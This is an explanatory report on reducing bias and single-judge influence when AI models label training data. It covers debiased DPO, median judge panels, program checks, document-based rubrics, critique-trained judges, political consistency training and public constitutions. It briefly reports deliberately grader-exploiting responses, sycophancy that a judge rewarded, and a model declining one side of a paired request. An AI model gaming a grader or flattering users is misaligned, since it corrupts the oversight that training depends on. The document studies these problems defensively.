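A developer can keep most of the savings from machine labels and still limit how much one judge decides. The remedies tried so far change the labels, the judge, the source of the facts or who writes the criteria. Most trials measured the trained model's general quality rather than whether its claims were true.

### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

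Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, treat a judge as an instrument that people can calibrate. Soft Preference Learning changes how strongly training follows the labels, whereas this method corrects the labels' effect. People and the judge both label a small set of pairs, and the differences between their labels give an estimate of the judge's bias. Debiased DPO subtracts that estimate from the training loss:

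corrected loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) ]

Here ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair. The first sum covers the N machine-labelled pairs, and the second covers the n pairs with both kinds of label. The weight wᵢ compares the probability of a pair's answers under the model that wrote the answers in the first set with their probability under the model that wrote those in the second. If one model wrote all the answers, every weight is 1.

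In an invented example, each pair contrasts an answer naming a current office-holder with one naming a former office-holder. An outdated judge prefers the former office-holder in 70 per cent of 10,000 pairs. In another 500 pairs, the judge does so 72 per cent of the time and people 10 per cent. If the policy treats all these pairs alike, correcting the loss amounts to correcting the share of labels:

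0.70 − (0.72 − 0.10) = 0.08

Adding the 500 human labels to the 10,000 machine labels would leave the share at 67 per cent. With β at 0.1 and a policy that starts evenly divided, the optimal policy would then name the former office-holder 99.9 per cent of the time, but would almost never do so after the correction.

Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on the remaining loss of reward, which is proportional to

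(1/βε) [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights) ]

where v measures the complexity of the set of possible policies, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and ε is a lower bound on the probabilities and weights involved. The middle term shows why a fairly good judge saves human labour. If it disagrees with people a quarter of the time, 500 human labels reduce that term as much as 2,000 would with ν at 1. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the human-labelled answers resemble the others closely enough. It also takes human preference as the target, so the method would faithfully preserve a misconception that the raters share.

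The table shows how often the trained models won comparisons against a baseline model or reference answers.

| Task | Machine and human labels simply mixed | Corrected | All labels accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows test random noise, which is an easier problem than bias. To imitate a faulty judge, Xia and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the accurate labels at random, then restored the accurate labels for a fifth of the pairs. For the last row, a small Qwen model acted as the judge and a larger one stood in for people. The correction closed about 60 per cent of the gap to accurate labels in that row, compared with 90 per cent on summaries. In a later experiment the larger model served as the unreliable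 judge, so "human" is a loose term for its labels here. Neither comparison method trained a model on the human-standard labels alone, so the results don't show how much the machine labels added.

A second method drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers. It also did better than simple mixing, but its summaries won only 71.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 85.3 per cent when the labels were accurate.

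These corrections weaken the third and fifth conditions, because a judge's bias has less effect once people have measured it. They don't affect the first, since one company can still supply nearly all the labels. A narrow bias could escape detection. If a topic makes up one pair in 10,000, a random sample of 500 will include no pairs on it about 95 per cent of the time. Someone therefore has to decide which disputed topics people should check, and that person gains some of the judge's influence over the labels.

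### A median of several judges

A panel limits the influence of an owner who biases one judge, because the other judges' scores also count. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Huawei used several frontier models to train a judge for questions about images. The models drafted rubrics independently, and a further step merged the drafts, with instructions to keep only criteria that most drafts supported. Several frontier models then scored sample answers on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team kept the median score.

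If four judges score a claim 0 and a fifth scores it 1, the mean is 0.2 but the median is 0, so the fifth judge doesn't change the median. If the other four split evenly between 0 and 1, the fifth judge alone decides the median. A panel therefore gives little protection on claims that already divide the judges, where an owner may have most reason to interfere. It also can't remove an error that most of its members share, as happened with Kohli's panel.

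A single model learned from the Huawei panel's verdicts on 18,251 examples, then graded all the policy's answers during the policy's training. On 1,000 test examples, this model matched the panel on 95.0 per cent of criteria, up from 71.7 per cent before its own training. Because the panel's verdicts were the standard, that figure doesn't show how often the panel was wrong. Yu and colleagues describe the panel's members only as frontier models, so it is unclear how many companies owned them.

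A panel of labellers from different companies would weaken the first and fifth conditions. It would weaken the second only as far as its members' errors differ. The fourth could become more likely to hold if developers all used the same panel, because they would again be training on the same labels.

### Facts that a program can check

For criteria with a definite answer, Yu and colleagues used a program instead of a judge to decide the verdict. A language model finds the relevant value in the response, and the program compares it with a stored answer. On the South African question, the model would report "Jacob Zuma", and the program would compare this with "Cyril Ramaphosa" and return 0. The model is never shown the stored answer, so it cannot disregard that answer for contradicting its training, as a judge may.

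Programs checked 61 per cent of the criteria in the judge's training data, and the judge scored the rest against a written reference. An answer that fails any essential criterion also receives a reward of zero, so good style can't make up for a false claim. In the earlier example of averaged ratings, an essential criterion for the president's name would have stopped the fluent answer naming Zuma from winning.

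To test the grading, the team built 1,000 defective responses. The table shows how often two kinds of them received undeserved credit.

| Grading method | No final answer given | Written to exploit the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks, stored answers hidden | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Stored answers visible to the model | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The improvement is modest. A language model still has to find the answer, and it can report one that the response never clearly gave.

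Yu and colleagues then trained a Qwen model on three sets of image questions. The full method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. They reported whichever saved version scored best on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of both methods.

When a question has a definite answer, program checks weaken the second, third and fifth conditions, because the judge's own beliefs matter much less. Control over what counts as correct moves to whoever wrote the answer key and, in this trial, also to the frontier models that wrote the accompanying criteria. The checks do not affect statements with no agreed answer.

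### Criteria built from documents

Many factual questions need a long answer that a program can't match against one value. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) drew criteria for such answers from documents. They took topics from Wikipedia and from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 divided each topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and kept only those that retrieved passages could answer. It then turned the narrowest questions into criteria and wrote one broad research question to match them.

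A topic such as South African politics might lead to the question of who replaced Zuma as president in 2018. The rubric could then require a report to name Ramaphosa, with the supporting passage on record. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 checked each question and its rubric, revising 91.5 per cent of these pairs and dropping 7.9 per cent. The remaining 9,064 had an average of seven criteria each, and 58 per cent of the criteria were factual.

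Zhu and colleagues tested whether these rubrics help a judge notice false claims. They took reports on 750 questions and made a second version of each with three to five details changed, such as a name, a date or a "not". With the document-based rubrics, the judge failed to score the accurate version higher in 46 cases. With rubrics written from the question and a set of search results, it failed in 99. However, the reports came from a model trained on document-based rubrics, so they may have covered the facts in those rubrics especially well.

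They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, with a larger Qwen model as judge. The rubric supplied half the reward, and the rest depended on format, citations and use of search. After 75 training steps, the average score on three benchmarks was 67.1 with the document-based rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics based on search results. The score was 67.0 when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-5.1 as the checker, so, as with the choice of judge for Tülu 3, no single company's model was essential.

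The method weakens the first condition by making the labeller easier to replace, and the third and fifth by letting anyone compare a criterion with the passage it is based on. But it now matters a great deal which documents the developer selects. A developer who substituted Grokipedia for Wikipedia would train a model to repeat Grokipedia's claims. If every developer used Wikipedia, their models would share its omissions, so the fourth condition could hold for a new reason. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections may not adequately cover medicine, law or fast-changing information.

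### Judges trained on human explanations

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so training can reward it for a correct choice made for a bad reason. *ENGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used written human critiques to reduce this problem.

Their data contained 12,000 pairs with a human critique and 48,000 with only a preference label. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turned the critiques into lists of key points. A helper model learned from these to write similar lists for the other pairs and to check the judge's explanations against them. It scored each explanation as

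q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of key points the explanation covers correctly, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. An explanation with three correct points, one omission and one error would score 6/9, or 0.67. The judge earned nothing for choosing the wrong answer, and 1 plus a weighted q for choosing the right one. If all its attempts on a pair failed, it could revise one after seeing which key points it had missed, but not which answer was correct.

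A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.9 on seven benchmarks for judges before training, 65.9 after training on correct choices alone, and 69.2 after training that also used the key points. In tests on a Gemma judge, GPT-5.5 assessed the explanations as unreliable for 17 per cent of correct choices, rising to 26 per cent when the reward for good explanations was removed. A policy trained with the Gemma judge scored 21.4 on a set of difficult chat prompts, compared with 19.2 when the judge had learned from choices alone. These benchmarks mix many tasks, including code and creative writing, so the averages don't show how much better the judges became at recognising false claims.

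EnGRICH mainly weakens the first condition, because a small developer can train and run its own judge instead of renting one. Human explanations might also weaken the second by correcting mistakes that models share, but the trial didn't measure this. EnGRICH doesn't fully remove the influence of outside judges. Its 48,000 labelled pairs include some from Tülu 3, whose labels came mostly from GPT-4o, and Qwen3.7-Max was used to interpret each human critique. The fifth condition could therefore still hold for the owners of those models, and developers who use the same critiques could still produce similar judges.

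### Equal treatment of opposing political positions

Disputed political claims often have no stored answer or agreed source. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model treat opposing sides alike without deciding which side is right. In their leading example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined a matching request about Islam and offered a more limited critique instead. Such a pattern can favour one side even if no answer contains a false statement.

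The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. In half of the training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic, then rated Qwen's answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The reward was highest for a rating of 3. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer received a low reward. In the other half, they rewarded the model for helping directly with requests from either side.

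GPT-5.5 evaluated the results on 50 pairs of opposing topics. Sentiment consistency, which measures whether the model uses similar tone and framing for both sides, rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the best score among the leading commercial and open models tested, at 47.4 per cent. Helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent.

The second measure is less informative than its name implies, because it averages the helpfulness of separate answers. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would score 50 per cent, as would one that half-helped both. At a score of 95.1 per cent, the average gap between the sides can't exceed about 10 points, but the starting score gives almost no information about balance. A public benchmark from Anthropic compares the two sides directly, and the model's score on it rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

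This training weakens the third condition for political slant, because answers that favour the judge's preferred side no longer earn a reward for doing so if the midpoint is fair. It doesn't affect the first or second condition. The fifth depends on Gemini, which both defined the midpoint and measured the distance from it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced example answers would skew the trained model's idea of balance. They audited the examples but haven't tried any written by people. If many developers adopted the same examples, their models would also become more alike, as the fourth condition requires.

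A balanced answer isn't necessarily true either, since the midpoint between a true claim about vaccines and a false one may be false. Phan and colleagues intend the method only for claims that left and right contest, not for positions on which there is consensus, but someone has to decide which claims are contested. They also suggest using it against sycophancy, with flattering and contrarian answers as the two extremes. A direct reward of this kind might work better than a written principle, since Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy despite a constitution that forbade it.

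### Principles written by the public

The public can also help write the principles a judge applies. The best-known early trial was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for an AI assistant and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups people by their voting patterns.

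Anthropic turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, and the public version emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The model performed about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's text. It showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two models' answers reflected similar political opinions.

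The public supplied statements for the criteria in this trial, but Anthropic still edited them into principles and used its own model to judge the answers. Judges can apply the same constitution differently, so influencing its text gives the public only partial control over training. Even if the public votes for accuracy, the judge still has to decide which disputed claims are accurate.

Public principles therefore weaken the fifth condition somewhat, because an owner can't set the written aims alone. They have little effect on the first three. The fourth would probably be more likely to hold if many developers used the same public constitution with the same judge. A developer could also change who applies the principles by having members of the public label a sample of answers and using those labels to correct the judge.

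By contrast, a more recent proposal replaces the public with models. Phan and colleagues accept that the midpoint between left and right isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers might instead follow the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on policy. They cite a method by Mazeika and colleagues that simulates the members with language models. This costs far less than assembling real people, but models would both supply the public's views and apply them, so any slant they share would enter at both stages.
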